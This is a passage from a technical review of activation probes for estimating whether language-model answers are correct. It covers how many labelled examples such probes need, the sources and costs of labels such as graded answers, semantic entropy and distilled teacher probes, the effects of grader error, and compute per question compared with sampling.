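A second approach shortens the vector before fitting. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the activations vary most and describes each vector by its position along the first 10 or 20 of them. A linear probe then needs only 10 or 20 weights per layer. PCA uses no labels, so it can draw on any number of ungraded answers. It fails if correctness mainly affects directions with little variance, because it discards those directions.

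Both approaches depend on the signal lying in relatively few directions, and there is some direct evidence that it does. For the correctness of computer programs, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) chose a six-dimensional subspace of each layer after a preliminary comparison of sizes. Finding such a subspace took several GPU-hours and pairs of examples drawn from 1,024 labelled programs, so a low-dimensional signal isn't necessarily easy to find.

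Subramani and colleagues, who developed the activation-based ACUTE protocol, used PCA to analyse how many dimensions the activations of Gemma-3-12B occupy on a tool-calling task. In the first 60% of the layers, a couple of components accounted for more than 95% of the variance, while later layers needed more. This is weaker evidence, since a direction can have high variance and no connection with correctness. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the late layers gave better confidence estimates than the early ones.

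### A worked example with two clouds

Suppose the activations for right and wrong answers form two clouds whose centres are a distance Δ apart. Within each cloud, each of the d coordinates varies independently with standard deviation σ. The ideal probe scores an answer by its position along the line between the centres. The developer doesn't know the centres, so she estimates them from n labelled examples, half of them right and half wrong. She averages the activations in each half and uses the difference between the two averages as the probe's weight vector w.

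Each average covers n/2 examples and has an error variance of 2σ²/n per coordinate, so their difference has a variance of 4σ²/n. Over d coordinates, the squared length of the error is about 4dσ²/n, while the squared length of the true difference is Δ². In high dimensions the error is almost at right angles to the true difference. The angle θ between w and the ideal direction is therefore given, approximately, by

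cos²θ = Δ² / (Δ² + 4dσ²/n).

Measured along w, the centres are Δcosθ apart. The score of a random right answer minus the score of a random wrong one has a mean of Δcosθ and a standard deviation of σ√2. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(Δcosθ / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If Δ = 1.5σ, even a probe that knew the exact centres would reach only 0.86.

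| Labels (n) | AUROC with d = 20 | AUROC with d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Only the ratio of d to n matters in the formula, so a probe with 4,096 dimensions needs 5,120 labels to reach the AUROC of 0.75 that a probe with 20 dimensions reaches with 25. If real activations were like the right-hand column, probes would need far more labels than most developers could collect.

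Real clouds, however, are long in a few directions and thin in most, so their effective number of dimensions is smaller than the length of the vector. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted difference-of-means probes to six open models, reading the last token of each question before the model answered. On trivia questions, 160 labels gave robust performance, and 2,560 did as well as the full set of 48,540. With noise spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the worked example predicts a rise from 0.71 to 0.84 between 2,560 and 48,540 labels. With 20 dimensions it predicts almost no change, which is much closer to the paper's result. The paper also found that larger models needed fewer labels.

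A probe may stop improving after relatively few labels while its performance is still modest. In that study, probes trained on all the labels had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.83 on trivia, and more labels would hardly have raised them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, probes trained on trivia stayed near chance no matter how many trivia labels they had.

### The 25-label result

ACUTE makes the most striking claim about small training sets. Its estimators average the activations for all of the model's output tokens within each layer and pass the result to a random forest, a collection of 500 decision trees that vote. The forest also receives the raw token probability. Subramani and colleagues tried forests on single layers, picking the best layer in each third of the network, and forests on the first 10 or 20 principal components of all layers together. Another version used only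 the similarity of each layer's activations to those of the last layer.

The main metric for scoring the estimators was AUC-EURO, which measures the value of decisions based on confidence. A system with threshold τ trusts every answer whose confidence exceeds τ. It earns 1 − τ for each right answer it trusts and τ for each wrong answer it rejects. Dividing its total by that of a perfect estimator gives a score between 0 and 1, and AUC-EURO is the average of that score over all thresholds. When half the answers are right, an estimator that reports the average accuracy as its confidence in every answer scores 0.75, so the useful range is from 0.75 to 1.

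The sample-size test used random subsets of 25, 50, 100, 200 and 500 examples from a set of 1,000 labelled tool calls by Gemma-3-12B, with 20 draws of each size. The forests trained on activations and on principal components did better with 25 labels than recalibrated token probability did with all 1,000.

Averaged over the models, the baseline, recalibrated token probability, had an AUC-EURO of 0.78 on tool calls, the same as a constant guess of the average accuracy. A probe with 25 labels therefore needed only some real signal to beat it. That is still an achievement for so few labels, but it doesn't mean that 25 labels are nearly as good as 1,000. The best ACUTE versions reached 0.87 or 0.88 with 1,000 labels. The result also doesn't show that a probe with 25 labels would beat a sampling method, because the experiments didn't include one.

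The single-layer results are also somewhat too high if the researchers picked the best layer by its evaluation scores. The reported data splits include training and evaluation sets but no separate validation set for making that choice. The main result doesn't depend on the choice of layer, however, because the forests on principal components use all layers and also beat the baseline with 25 labels.

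The learning curve covers only one task and one model, but the other experiments give some idea of how far it generalizes. On MMLU, each of the 57 subjects had its own estimator, trained on 50 to 200 labels, and the late-layer version averaged 0.83 over six models, against 0.79 for the best recalibrated token probability. On summaries of scientific papers, nearly 2,000 labels produced almost no gain (0.78 against 0.77). The labels there counted a summary as correct if its wording overlapped enough with a reference summary. Activations may contain little information about that overlap, in which case more labels wouldn't help.

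An earlier method needed more labels to overtake its baseline, even though it had far fewer inputs. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) decoded a draft of the output from each intermediate layer of a model and used a second model to measure how similar each draft was to the final output. For Llama-3-8B, this gives 31 similarity scores, plus the token probability as a 32nd input. The task was again tool calling. The probes were trained on 25 to 750 labels, by splitting 1,500 examples into separate groups of each size and repeating the split 100 times.

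With 150 labels or fewer, recalibrated token probability was the best method. It has a single input, so a small training set is enough to fit its curve, but it stopped improving at about 150 labels. A random forest on the MICE inputs did better with 300 labels than recalibrated token probability did with all 1,500. The two studies used different data and models, so the numbers 25 and 300 aren't directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that the number of labels a probe needs depends less on how many inputs it has than on how clearly those inputs separate right answers from wrong ones and how strong a simple method it has to beat.

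### The case for training the whole model

Earlier work had given some reason to doubt that a probe on fixed activations was enough. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared three ways to use graded answers, with Llama 2 and Mistral models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The first trained a small neural network as a probe on the last layer and left the language model fixed. The second added LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small set of trainable weights inside the language model, so that training could change the activations. The third also used LoRA, but asked the model in words whether the answer was correct and trained it to reply.

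"Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know" tests fine-tuning on between 200 and about 20,000 graded answers. Around 1,000 were enough to beat the simpler baselines and worked almost as well as 20,000. Performance kept improving with more examples, but more slowly after about 5,000. The fixed-activation probe beat the baselines on multiple-choice questions but did poorly when models had to write their own answers. The paper concludes that training through the model's features is necessary for good performance.

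One of their control experiments strengthens the objection. Classifiers that used general-purpose text embeddings from a separate model, with no access to the language model's activations, did about as well as the probe. The probe may therefore have learned mainly which topics are hard for the language model.

Later results show that fixed activations can work for written answers. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.881 over 50 random splits for predicting whether a program will pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for a predictor that uses only prompt length. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to 458 programming problems and reached 0.91 and 0.90 for two small coding models. The trivia probes from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also dealt with free-form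 answers.

Some of the difference may come from which layers the probes used. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues usually found the best layer between the middle and the end of the network, whereas the 2024 probe used only the last layer. With 900 labels, Sun and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.893 from the last layer of Qwen3-4B, 0.916 from a middle layer and 0.948 from all layers together. The newer models may also have clearer signals, and the 2024 probe had to generalize from a mixture of 16 datasets to MMLU.

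Probes may still rely partly on the topic of the question, however. In the programming experiment, a classifier based only on the words in each problem scored 0.86 and 0.84, so the activations added about 0.05. On trivia, a classifier that read embeddings of the question beat the activation probe for five of the six models when the test questions came from the same dataset. The classifier did worse than the probe on most other kinds of question, which suggests that the activations contain something more general. These results don't establish that a probe is as good as LoRA with the same labels, because the studies of ACUTE, trivia and programming did not fit a LoRA estimator. The evidence contradicts the claim that a useful ranking requires training through the model, but such training may still give a better one.

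### When errors are rare

Most of the experiments above had many right and many wrong answers. A deployed model that is right 95% of the time gives only about 50 wrong answers in every 1,000 that someone grades. In the worked example, unequal numbers replace the term 4/n with

1/n₁ + 1/n₀,

where n₁ is the number of wrong answers and n₀ the number of right ones. For 50 and 950 this is 0.021, the same as for 190 answers split evenly. Grading more right answers barely helps. Even an unlimited supply would leave 1/50, which is equivalent to 200 evenly split answers. To collect 512 examples of each class, as *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* did for its probe, a developer at 95% accuracy would have to grade more than 10,000 answers.

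The correct answers are still worth keeping, because discarding 900 of them to balance the classes would leave only 100 answers, half correct and half wrong. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested this choice on two other tasks, detecting spam emails and dishonest replies, in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes on a few examples of the rare class and either the same number of examples of the common class or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

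For the five best types of probe, the larger set of common examples raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty when there were 1 to 10 rare examples. With 50 to 150 rare examples, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. The gain also shrinks in the worked example when there are more rare examples. With 20 dimensions, Δ = 1.5σ and five rare examples, increasing the common examples from five to 1,750 raises AUROC from 0.69 to 0.74. With 100 rare examples, the same increase adds less than 0.01.

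It is less clear how well a handful of wrong answers would work for a correctness probe. Spam is a fairly uniform category that language models recognize easily. Wrong answers can come from a missing fact, a misread question or an arithmetic slip, and five examples may not include all of these. Tyagi and Heimersheim also excluded cases where the model didn't know the right answer, which a correctness probe has to detect, because they wanted their probes to detect dishonesty rather than ignorance.

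In an experiment on spam detection, doubling the rare class, spam, with emails written by a language model raised the probes' AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but expanding it ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse. For probes that predict whether an answer is correct, the closest equivalent is to write more of the kinds of questions the model often gets wrong, though someone would still have to grade the answers.

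Rare errors also make a probe harder to test. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width and the true AUROC is 0.85. With 1,000 test answers, the 95% margin of error on the measured AUROC is about ±0.02 if half of the answers are wrong, and about ±0.05 if only 50 are.

This complicates a finding by Lugoloobi and colleagues, who asked GPT-OSS-20B to reason briefly or at length on mathematics problems. More reasoning raised its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of a linear probe on the prompt fell from 0.78 to 0.64. They suggest that extended reasoning makes success harder to predict from the earlier activations. That is plausible, but the higher accuracy also left fewer wrong answers for the probe to learn from. The scores are averages over three test sets, one of which has only 30 competition problems. At the highest reasoning setting,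 the model got 93.3% of those right, so the AUROC for that set, which makes up a third of the average, was calculated from only two wrong answers.

### Labels for ranking, calibration and settings

The small example counts in learning curves usually include only the examples used to fit the probe. Choosing a layer, converting the probe's scores into probabilities and testing the result can all require more labelled examples.

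| Study | Labels for fitting | Further labels before testing | Purpose of the further labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, trivia | 160 to 48,540 | 10,000 | Choosing the layer |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues, programming | 458 | 114 | Choosing layer, token and penalty; calibration |
| Subramani and colleagues, MICE | 25 to 1,500 | 750 | Choosing the classifier's settings |
| Kapoor and colleagues | 200 to about 20,000 | 2,000 | Calibration |
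| Subramani and colleagues, ACUTE tool calls | 25 to 1,000 | None reported | |

Ranking needs the fewest labels because it depends only on the direction of w. The trivia probe with 160 labels is an example, since it produces only a position along a line. But the layer it reads was chosen using 10,000 other labelled questions, so the probe depended on more than 160 labels in total.

Comparing layers can take more labels than fitting a probe to any one of them. With 100 validation answers, half of them wrong, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.04. If sixteen layers were equally good and their random errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear about 0.07 better than it was. Neighbouring layers tend to make the same errors, so the overestimate is smaller in practice, but it grows with the number of candidates compared. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried every layer,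 several token positions and eight penalty strengths, which makes 896 candidates for a model with 28 layers and four positions. They then scored the winner once on separate test questions. This gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen probe's performance but doesn't guarantee that it was the best candidate.

Developers can reduce the number of labelled examples they set aside for choosing a probe's layer and settings. Fitting the probe on all layers joined together, with a strong regularisation penalty, removes the choice of layer. In Sun and colleagues' tests, it also raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 over the better of the two single layers they tried. Applying PCA to all layers also removes the choice of layer, and it gives the probe fewer inputs. Tyagi and Heimersheim set aside no validation examples for their main results because they had too few positives to spare. They kept the probe settings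 fixed, and for their spam probe on Gemma-2-9B they used the layer that an earlier study had found to be best. Developers can also use cross-validation, which divides the labelled examples into, for example, five parts, fits the probe on four and scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for scoring. Every example then helps with both fitting the probe and choosing its settings, although the best setting's score still slightly overstates its performance.

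Calibrating a probe requires labelled examples that weren't used to train it, because its probabilities for its own training examples may be close to 0 or 1 even if it is often wrong on new ones. Fitting a two-parameter curve on fresh examples corrects much of this. When Subramani and colleagues tested such corrections, they set aside a fifth of each training set, which was 200 labels for tool calls, and calibration error generally fell. Checking the probabilities takes more labels, because measuring the share of right answers to within about ±0.10 in each of ten confidence bins requires up to 100 labels per bin, or 1,000 in all.

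Rare errors add another step. Developers often give the few wrong answers extra weight, so that both classes count equally in the fit. Tyagi and Heimersheim did this for their linear probes. The probe's probabilities then apply to an imaginary population in which half the answers are wrong. If the true accuracy is a, the correction is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(q / (1 − q)) + ln(a / (1 − a)),

where q is the weighted probe's output and p the corrected probability. At 95% accuracy, an output of 0.5 becomes 0.95, and an output of 0.1 becomes 0.68. Without the correction, software that withholds every answer below 0.5 would withhold many that are probably right. The correction changes no rankings and needs only an estimate of a, which 400 randomly chosen graded answers give to within about ±0.02.

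## Where the labels come from and what they cost

A learning curve counts all labelled examples equally, but some take much more work to produce than others. One label may take a single generated answer and a string comparison, while another takes eleven generated answers or a web search for every name and date in a long reply. The kind of label also determines what the probe learns to predict.

| Label | Answers generated per question | Grades per question | What the probe predicts |
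|---|---|---|---|
| One graded answer | 1 | 1 | Whether the model's answer is right |
| Expected accuracy | Often 10 to 100 | One for each distinct answer | How often a fresh answer would be right |
| Semantic entropy | About 11 | None | Whether the model's answers vary in meaning |
| Another probe's output | 1 | None, once the other probe exists | What the other probe would report after the answer |

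### One graded answer or many

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" 70% of the time when asked for the capital of Australia. If a developer grades one randomly sampled answer, the label is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The expected loss for a prediction p is −0.7 ln(p) − 0.3 ln(1−p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. A probe trained on single sampled answers therefore also learns to estimate expected accuracy, but from noisier labels.

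Grading the greedy answer gives the probe a different target. The greedy answer is "Canberra" whether the model gives it 70% or 95% of the time, so the label is 1 in both cases. These labels suit a system that always shows the greedy answer.

When each question has several graded answers, the label is the share that are correct. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, sampled 50 answers per question and fitted linear probes to the measured accuracy. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated with that accuracy at 0.80. On held-out questions, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy. Answers with the same meaning can share a grade. The ten answers to the Curie question had three meanings, so a person would have to grade only three of them.

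An estimate p of expected accuracy can also be used to predict the probability that at least one of k attempts will succeed, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The grade of a single answer is a poor substitute for p because it is always 0 or 1, even when the chance of success is 30%. Yang and colleagues compared the two for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. For 64 attempts, the mean squared error was 0.013 with a probe's estimate and 0.154 with the true grade of one sampled answer.

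### Ten answers or a hundred

Yang and colleagues also tested how many answers an expected-accuracy label needs. They trained linear probes for three open models on seven datasets: two of factual questions, three of mathematics and two of general exams. Each probe uses only the question, averaging the last token's activations over all layers and applying one set of weights. The training sets ranged from 348 questions for GPQA, a graduate-level science test, to 12,000 for MATH, and each label came from 100 sampled answers.

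For two of the datasets, the researchers also trained probes on labels from ten answers per question, which cut the compute needed to generate answers to a tenth. The table compares Brier scores measured against expected accuracy. The constant guess is the model's average accuracy on the test questions, and its score is calculated from the paper's published averages.

| Brier score (Yang and colleagues) | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
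|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 100 answers per label | 0.1101 | 0.1163 | 0.1027 |
| TriviaQA, 10 answers per label | 0.1117 | 0.1083 | 0.0859 |
| TriviaQA, constant guess | 0.191 | 0.192 | 0.158 |
| GSM8K, 100 answers per label | 0.0364 | 0.0377 | 0.0291 |
| GSM8K, 10 answers per label | 0.0370 | 0.0371 | 0.0290 |
| GSM8K, constant guess | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.027 |

On TriviaQA, the probe for Olmo-3-7B scored almost the same with ten answers as with a hundred, and the probes for the other two models did better with ten. Noisier labels shouldn't improve a probe, so gpt-oss-20b's improvement of 0.017 probably reflects chance differences between training runs. The experiment couldn't reliably detect a loss smaller than that. The GSM8K results are little help in judging label quality, because the probes there barely beat a constant guess for two models and did worse than a constant guess for the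 third.

The TriviaQA result is still to be expected, given the sizes of the errors. For Olmo-3-7B, the published scores imply that the correctness of a single answer has an average variance of about 0.059 around the question's expected accuracy. Averaging ten answers reduces that to 0.006, and averaging a hundred to 0.0006. The probe's squared error is about 0.110, so the squared distance between a label and the probe's prediction is about 0.116 with ten answers and 0.111 with a hundred, a difference of only 5%.

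### How to spend 10,000 answers

A developer who can afford to generate and grade 10,000 answers could use them on 100 questions with 100 answers each, 1,000 questions with ten each, or 10,000 questions with one each. A rough calculation favours more questions. In ordinary linear regression, a limited training set adds an error of about

d × (s² + v/k) / n,

where d is the effective number of dimensions, n is the number of questions and k is the number of answers per question. Here s² is the error that would remain even with exact labels, and v is the variance of a single answer's correctness. The Olmo-3-7B figures for TriviaQA give s² = 0.110 and v = 0.059.

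| Questions | Answers per question | Added error if d = 20 | Added error if d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.022 | 0.111 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.002 |

Sampling more answers per question reduces only the v/k term, while adding questions reduces the whole expression. But if 20 dimensions are enough, going from 1,000 questions to 10,000 makes little practical difference, because the added error is already small compared with 0.110.

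This assumes that questions are free. If each new question costs as much as c generated answers, because someone has to write it and find a reference answer, the formula gives the best number of answers per question as about √(0.54c). Ten answers per question would be best only if a question cost as much as nearly 190 answers, which could happen when a specialist has to write every reference answer. A developer may also run out of suitable questions, and then sampling more answers is the only way to improve the labels.

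Yang and colleagues didn't test this trade-off. They kept the number of questions fixed when they reduced the number of answers, and they didn't train any probes on single answers. Their result shows that a developer can cut the number of answers by nine-tenths with little apparent loss, but not how much the probe would gain if those answers were used for new questions instead.

### Labels that need no grader

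Semantic entropy can provide labels for questions with no known answer. Kossen and colleagues introduced probes trained this way in 2024. For each training question, the model generates a greedy answer, and the software stores the activations from one layer and token. The model then generates ten more answers at temperature 1, and their semantic entropy becomes the label for the stored activations.

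Kossen and colleagues converted each entropy to "high" or "low", partly to allow a fair comparison with probes trained on correctness. They chose the threshold that minimizes the total squared distance between each entropy and its group's mean. Suppose five questions have entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.9, 1.8 and 2.0. A threshold between 0.9 and 1.8 gives a total of 0.44, the lowest of any split. The Curie question, with an entropy of 0.90, would then be labelled "low", the same as a question on which all ten answers agreed. A logistic regression trained on these labels estimates the probability that a new question has high entropy.

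The researchers tested the method on four question sets, with models from 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. The probes distinguished high from low entropy with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.95, and did only slightly worse when they used activations from before the model answered. Some of this accuracy came from recognizing the type of question. BioASQ includes many yes-or-no questions, which allow few answers and so tend to have low entropy.

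Another experiment gave better evidence that the probes detect uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer along with each TriviaQA question, which reduced the model's average entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, even though its training questions had no such passages.

On familiar question sets, entropy probes identified wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 2.0 points in favour of correctness probes to 2.8 points in favour of entropy probes, where a point is 0.01. On question sets left out of training, entropy probes did better for every model. With short answers, their advantage was 10.5 points for Mistral-7B, 9.9 for Phi-3, 7.9 for Llama-2-70B and 7.7 for Llama-2-7B. With full-sentence answers, it was 6.2 points for Llama-3-70B and 2.2 for Llama-2-70B. Entropy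 probes still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten new answers to each test question.

Kossen and colleagues suggest two explanations for the better transfer. The first is that entropy is a property of the model, so activations may encode it more directly than they encode correctness, which also depends on facts about the world. In support of this, entropy probes predicted entropy more accurately than correctness probes predicted correctness. The second is that correctness probes may learn features specific to the training set, such as which topics the model does badly on.

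The comparison used the same questions for both kinds of probe, but an entropy label takes ten more generated answers than a correctness label. With the same number of generated answers, a correctness probe could have trained on eleven times as many questions. A developer with reference answers could also grade the ten samples and use the grades to compute an expected-accuracy label, which the study did not try. The case for entropy labels is strongest when grading is expensive or impossible, because a developer can compute them for any suitable set of questions.

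### Errors that entropy labels hide

Later studies found that when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, that answer gets a low-entropy label, so the probe learns to treat it as safe. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found many such cases in four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, a large group of questions had almost zero entropy, but the model got some of them wrong. A probe trained on correctness often gave these wrong answers a higher risk.

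Whether a correctness probe outperforms full semantic entropy depends on the model. On TriviaQA, the probe had a higher AUROC for Qwen3-4B (0.888 against 0.844), the same for Gemma-3-4B, and a lower one for Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B. If entropy ranks a model's errors poorly, a probe trained to predict entropy will probably do so too. A developer therefore needs to grade a few answers to check how well entropy ranks errors, even when using an entropy probe. Phillips and colleagues combined an entropy probe with a correctness probe and got a higher average AUROC than with the entropy probe alone on all three of their question sets.

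The problem is worst on questions that invite common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that on TruthfulQA, a test made up of such questions, average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. Entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for correctness probes. Sampling five answers per question at a temperature of 0.7 may have hidden some of the variation. In *HACK* (2025), Mistral models gave more low-entropy wrong answers at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

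Entropy labels therefore depend on the sampling settings, but expected accuracy is more stable. When Yang and colleagues halved the temperature of Olmo-3-7B from 0.6 to 0.3, its average accuracy on TriviaQA changed only from 48.8% to 49.3%. The ranking of questions by expected accuracy also stayed almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

### Labels from another probe

Activations usually contain more information about correctness after the model has answered than before. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Sahil Kale used this to improve probes that read only the question. The method first trains a "teacher" probe on activations from after the answer, with graded answers as labels. It then trains a "student" probe to match the teacher's probabilities using activations from before the answer. After training, only the student runs, so the system gets a confidence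 estimate before generating an answer.

The teacher's probabilities can be more detailed than grades. Two right answers both get a grade of 1, but the teacher might give 0.95 to one and 0.55 to the other. If the second answer was a lucky guess, the lower value is the better label.

Kale tested the method with five open models on nine datasets, covering factual recall, logic and mathematics. With the full training data, students ranked questions better than probes trained directly on grades. On factual questions, the average AUROC was 0.731 for students, 0.696 for directly trained probes and 0.756 for teachers. The students' advantage over direct training was larger in logic (0.696 against 0.628) and smaller in mathematics (0.652 against 0.634).

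The study also measured learning curves with 25 to 500 training examples. The table shows calibration error (lower is better), averaged over the three subject areas.

| Calibration error (Kale) | Direct, 25 examples | Student, 25 examples | Direct, 500 examples | Student, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.337 | 0.276 | 0.231 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3-7B | 0.319 | 0.295 | 0.261 | 0.229 |
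| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.311 | 0.270 | 0.246 | 0.175 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.268 | 0.244 | 0.200 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.280 | 0.238 | 0.189 | 0.164 |

With 25 examples, the student had a lower calibration error than the directly trained probe for every model. The curves largely levelled off at 300 to 400 examples. These errors are still large. Always guessing the average accuracy would give a calibration error near zero, so the AUROC results are better evidence that the students learned something useful.

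The figure of 25 also excludes most of the labels the method needs. Kale trained the teacher on the full training split of 1,080 questions (60% of 1,800), with a tenth of them reserved for choosing the layer. A developer who follows this method therefore has to grade about 1,080 answers before training the student on 25 examples. With that many grades, direct training is a better option, since direct training on 500 grades gave an average calibration error of 0.225 over the five models, compared with 0.265 for the student with 25 examples. The results support using distillation to get more out of about a thousand grades, but they don't show that 25 grades are enough.

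Distillation could save grading in another way, because a trained teacher can label new questions without a grader, using only one generated answer per question. Kale didn't test this, because the student's examples came from the same split that trained the teacher. The teacher's probabilities are also likely to be too extreme on its own training examples, so new questions might give the student better labels as well as more of them.

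### Annotating long answers

An answer of several paragraphs may contain dozens of claims, some right and some wrong, so a single grade is of little use. Fact-checking systems can split the answer into claims and search for evidence on each. But one sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches and calls to a language model.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) simplified the task by labelling entities, such as names, dates and citations. They had Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, find the entities in each answer and look for evidence that they were correct. They counted an entity as fabricated if the evidence contradicted it or was insufficient. Each token in an entity got that entity's label, so one answer provided many training examples. They still describe the annotation as expensive. They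 used about 25,000 annotated answers for their two main models, and 2,000 for each of three others.

Labels from short answers were cheaper but only a partial substitute for labels from long answers. Linear probes trained on trivia answers and tested on long answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, whatever the size of the training set. Semantic entropy, which needs no grader, also did poorly: a version adapted to long answers had an AUROC of 0.71 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.87 for a linear probe.

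Developers can save more by reusing annotations. Whether a citation is fabricated doesn't depend on which model wrote it, so a developer can run a new model over already annotated text and collect its activations. Obeso and colleagues trained a detector for Mistral-Small-24B on annotated answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a detector trained on Mistral's own answers. Developers can't reuse labels for expected accuracy or semantic entropy this way, because those labels describe the model that generated the answers.

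### When the grader is wrong

Obeso and colleagues measured how often their automated grader made mistakes. A human annotator checked a sample of 50 labels and agreed with 84% of them, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. In a second test, they inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The grader caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

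Suppose a grader makes mistakes at random, rejecting right answers with probability a and accepting wrong ones with probability b. The average label for a question with expected accuracy μ is then

b + (1 − a − b)μ.

With the error rates from the Wikipedia test, this is 0.194 + 0.648μ. The labels preserve the order of the questions, but they run from 0.19 to 0.84 instead of 0 to 1. A probe trained on them would assign a confidence of only 0.84 to an answer that is certainly right. The probe also needs more labels because the signal is weaker. In the earlier example with two clouds of activations, it would need about 2.4 times as many to find the right direction equally well.

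Random mistakes by the grader also limit the AUROC a probe can achieve in testing. With these error rates, even a perfect detector could score no more than about 0.82 if the same grader labelled the test answers. Yet the linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.87. Either the grader makes fewer mistakes on ordinary answers than on the Wikipedia passages, or the probe has learned to reproduce some of the grader's mistakes, in which case the test score would overstate how well the probe detects real errors.

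Systematic grading mistakes can bias a probe even when they are rare. Kale graded answers to factual questions by exact matching after standardizing the text, which can reject a right answer because of its wording. If a model tends to answer questions about one topic in full sentences, the probe may learn that the model is unreliable on that topic. More questions or more answers per question won't correct this, because the grader will repeat the mistake. To find such errors, a developer can have a person regrade a random sample of answers.

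## Compute per question and the break-even number of questions

A linear probe adds about 8,000 arithmetic operations to each question. Sampling ten answers adds from a few trillion to nearly a quadrillion, depending mostly on how long the answers are. But the probe's training examples also take compute, so the probe uses less in total than sampling only after a certain number of questions.

### Operations per token

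To process one token, a language model multiplies each of its weights by a number and adds the result to a running total. A forward pass therefore takes about two operations per weight per token, or 1.6 × 10^10 operations per token for a model with 8 billion weights. A linear probe on 4,096 activations also does two operations per weight, about 8,000 in all, so the model's forward pass for one token takes about two million times as many operations as the probe.

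The rule counts only active weights, meaning those the model uses for a given token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it needs fewer operations per token than an 8-billion-weight model that uses all of its weights. The rule also leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones in the attention step, which adds about 9% over a 5,000-token answer for a model like Qwen3-8B.

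| Operations, 8-billion-weight model | 20-token answer | 5,000-token reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 3.2 × 10^11 | 8 × 10^13 |
| Ten answers | 3.2 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^14 |
| Linear probe | 8 × 10^3 | 8 × 10^3 |

Ten short answers total 200 tokens, while ten reasoning traces total 50,000. A probe therefore saves 250 times as much compute per question when it replaces ten traces as when it replaces ten short answers.

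More elaborate probes also need little compute compared with sampling. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, trained probes to predict the next value a model would give in a time series and how much its samples would vary. Each probe for a single statistic, such as the median, consists of two small neural networks that take input from eight layers of Llama-2-7B. Together the networks have about 34 million weights, so running them takes about 70 million operations. Llama-2-7B writes each digit as a separate token, so sampling one five-digit number takes 70 billion operations, a thousand times as many.

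Yang and colleagues note that verbalized confidence often takes hundreds of forward passes. P(True) takes one token for Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B, but they list it as requiring a full response for gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model.

### Measured times

Subramani and colleagues timed one of their ACUTE estimators on tool calls by Qwen3-30B-A3B. Generating a call took 15.75 seconds on average on two L40S GPUs, and the estimator's random forest took 0.00007 seconds, about 225,000 times less. The forest's time is averaged over many examples and excludes collecting and compressing the activations. Still, the overhead would be negligible even if generation became a hundred times faster.

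Piskorz and colleagues timed the whole probing process, including the forward pass that produces the activations. It took 0.034 seconds on one H100, a data-centre GPU, compared with 1.59 seconds to sample one number. This comparison is appropriate when only the estimate is needed. If the system also answers the question, it has to process the prompt anyway, so the probe adds only its own calculation.

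### Reading confidence before or after the answer

According to *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, a probe that reads activations after the answer uses 2.2 to 2.5 times as much compute as one that reads them before, because the model first has to write the answer. The ratio grows with the length of the answer. With a 50-token question and a 5,000-token reasoning trace, the model would process about 100 times as many tokens as it would for the question alone.

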